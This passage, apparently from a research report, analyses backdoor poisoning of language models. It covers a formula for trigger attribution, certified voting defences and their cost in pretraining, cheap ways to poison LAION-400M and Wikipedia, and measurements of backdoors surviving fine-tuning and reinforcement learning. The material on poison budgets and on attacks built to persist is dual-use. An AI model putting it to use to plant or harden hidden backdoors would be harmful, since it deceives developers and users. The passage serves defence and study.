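Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave the cause of the behaviour ambiguous. The trigger and the task always appear together, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule out that link, which leaves the trigger. In a simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

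$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. (These are not the $a$ and $q$ in Halder and colleagues' theory.)

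Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%.

With a lot of clean data, the last fraction is nearly zero, and $L$ depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. This resembles the pattern Souly and colleagues found in pretraining, but Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. The formula also leaves out some effects, such as the backdoor weakening again when poisoned examples became so rare that many batches contained none.

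### Proofs that already assume the worst

Levine and Feizi's voting proof covers both kinds of attack because it assumes the attacker controls the vote of every model trained on any poison, whatever the poison looks like and however it interacts with clean data. Ghitu and Wicker's stability certificates for generated text do the same. Abstract Gradient Training also covers such effects when its threat model lets the attacker replace examples with anything. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound on average loss assumes that poison useful to the attacker gets past the filter.

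A proof may not apply if its threat model is narrower than the attack. Weber and colleagues' smoothing proof covers small changes to pixels, and a certificate against flipped labels does not cover new training examples.

The number of poisoned examples still has to be within the certificate's radius. Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones. Certifying an answer against 500 insertions requires at least 1,000 models that all agree, each trained on about 100 examples. Each model in the tool-calling test also received about 100 examples, so a certificate of this size may be feasible for some fine-tuning tasks.

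Poisoned examples count as changes, and the clean contrasting examples also count if the attacker, rather than the developer, supplies them. A certificate applies to one complete dataset, so a developer who adds clean data later has to retrain the affected models and recalculate the radius.

### From training data to a deployed product

An attacker first has to get poison into the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The dataset lists web addresses instead of storing the images, so an attacker can buy expired addresses and change what later users download. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text used for training, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining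 dataset.

A backdoor planted in pretraining must survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this fully, but at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, more than 600 times the smallest share in the 250-document study. The researchers also gave the attack 32 attempts at each task, which makes it look more reliable than a single attempt would.

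*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measured how much of a backdoor remained in agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows attack success rates for two attacks, one designed to survive later training.

| Attack and model size | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 billion | 49% | 55% |
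| Ordinary, 7 billion | 40% | 44% |
| Designed to persist, 3 billion | 74% | 74% |
| Designed to persist, 7 billion | 80% | 81% |

The ordinary attack had worked every time before the clean training. In another version of the test, reinforcement learning raised the attack's success rate from 51% to 70%. Later training can therefore weaken a backdoor, but developers cannot rely on it to remove one.

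All of these results are demonstrations or estimates. The researchers poisoned models they had trained themselves, and the estimates for LAION-400M and Wikipedia describe what an attacker could do. The test on GPT-3.5-turbo came closest to a deployed product because it used a commercial service, but it affected only the researchers' fine-tuned copies.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pretrained components. It does not set a poisoning budget or require a mathematical proof.

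Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, which is a judgement about overall risk rather than a certificate. The report lists as a limitation that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A hidden backdoor would be misalignment of this kind.

### What it would cost to cover pretraining

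To cover pretraining, a developer could split the pretraining data among separate models and have them vote on each token, as Ghitu and Wicker do with fine-tuning data. Tolerating 250 inserted documents requires the winning token to lead by 500 votes, or 501 if a tie would go against it. The developer needs at least that many models even if they all choose the same token, and more if they don't.

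The table applies this to the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models. The last column gives the model size that suits each amount of data at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Winner's lead, as a share of all votes | Models needed | Tokens per model | Suitable model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 520 million | 26 million parameters |
| 50% | 1,000 | 260 million | 13 million parameters |
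| 20% | 2,500 | 104 million | 5.2 million parameters |

Computation would not be the main obstacle. Training 500 models with 26 million parameters each takes about one five-hundredth of the compute needed to train one model with 13 billion. Running all 500 takes about as much compute as running the large one, because they have the same number of parameters in total. But each small model would be less than a tenth the size of the GPT-2 model in the unlearning experiments, so voting among them would probably produce far worse text than the single large model.

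More data would allow larger models. With 15 trillion tokens, each of the 500 models could train on 30 billion, enough for 1.5 billion parameters, which is slightly larger than the models in the tool-calling test. But the same data would be enough for a single model with 750 billion parameters, so the developer would still give up most of the capability that the data could provide.

Every step before the split would also have to treat each document separately. If the developer removes duplicates by comparing all the documents, or trains a quality filter on the whole collection, one poisoned document could change which other documents the models receive, and the proof would no longer hold. Later fine-tuning would need the same separation.

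Voting might in practice stop much larger attacks than the proof covers. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor and 250 were enough, regardless of dataset size. If that also holds for much smaller models, an attacker would need between 25,000 and 62,500 poisoned documents to capture half of the 500 voters. Even with three voters, the attacker would need between 200 and 500 to capture two, although the certificate would cover only one poisoned document.
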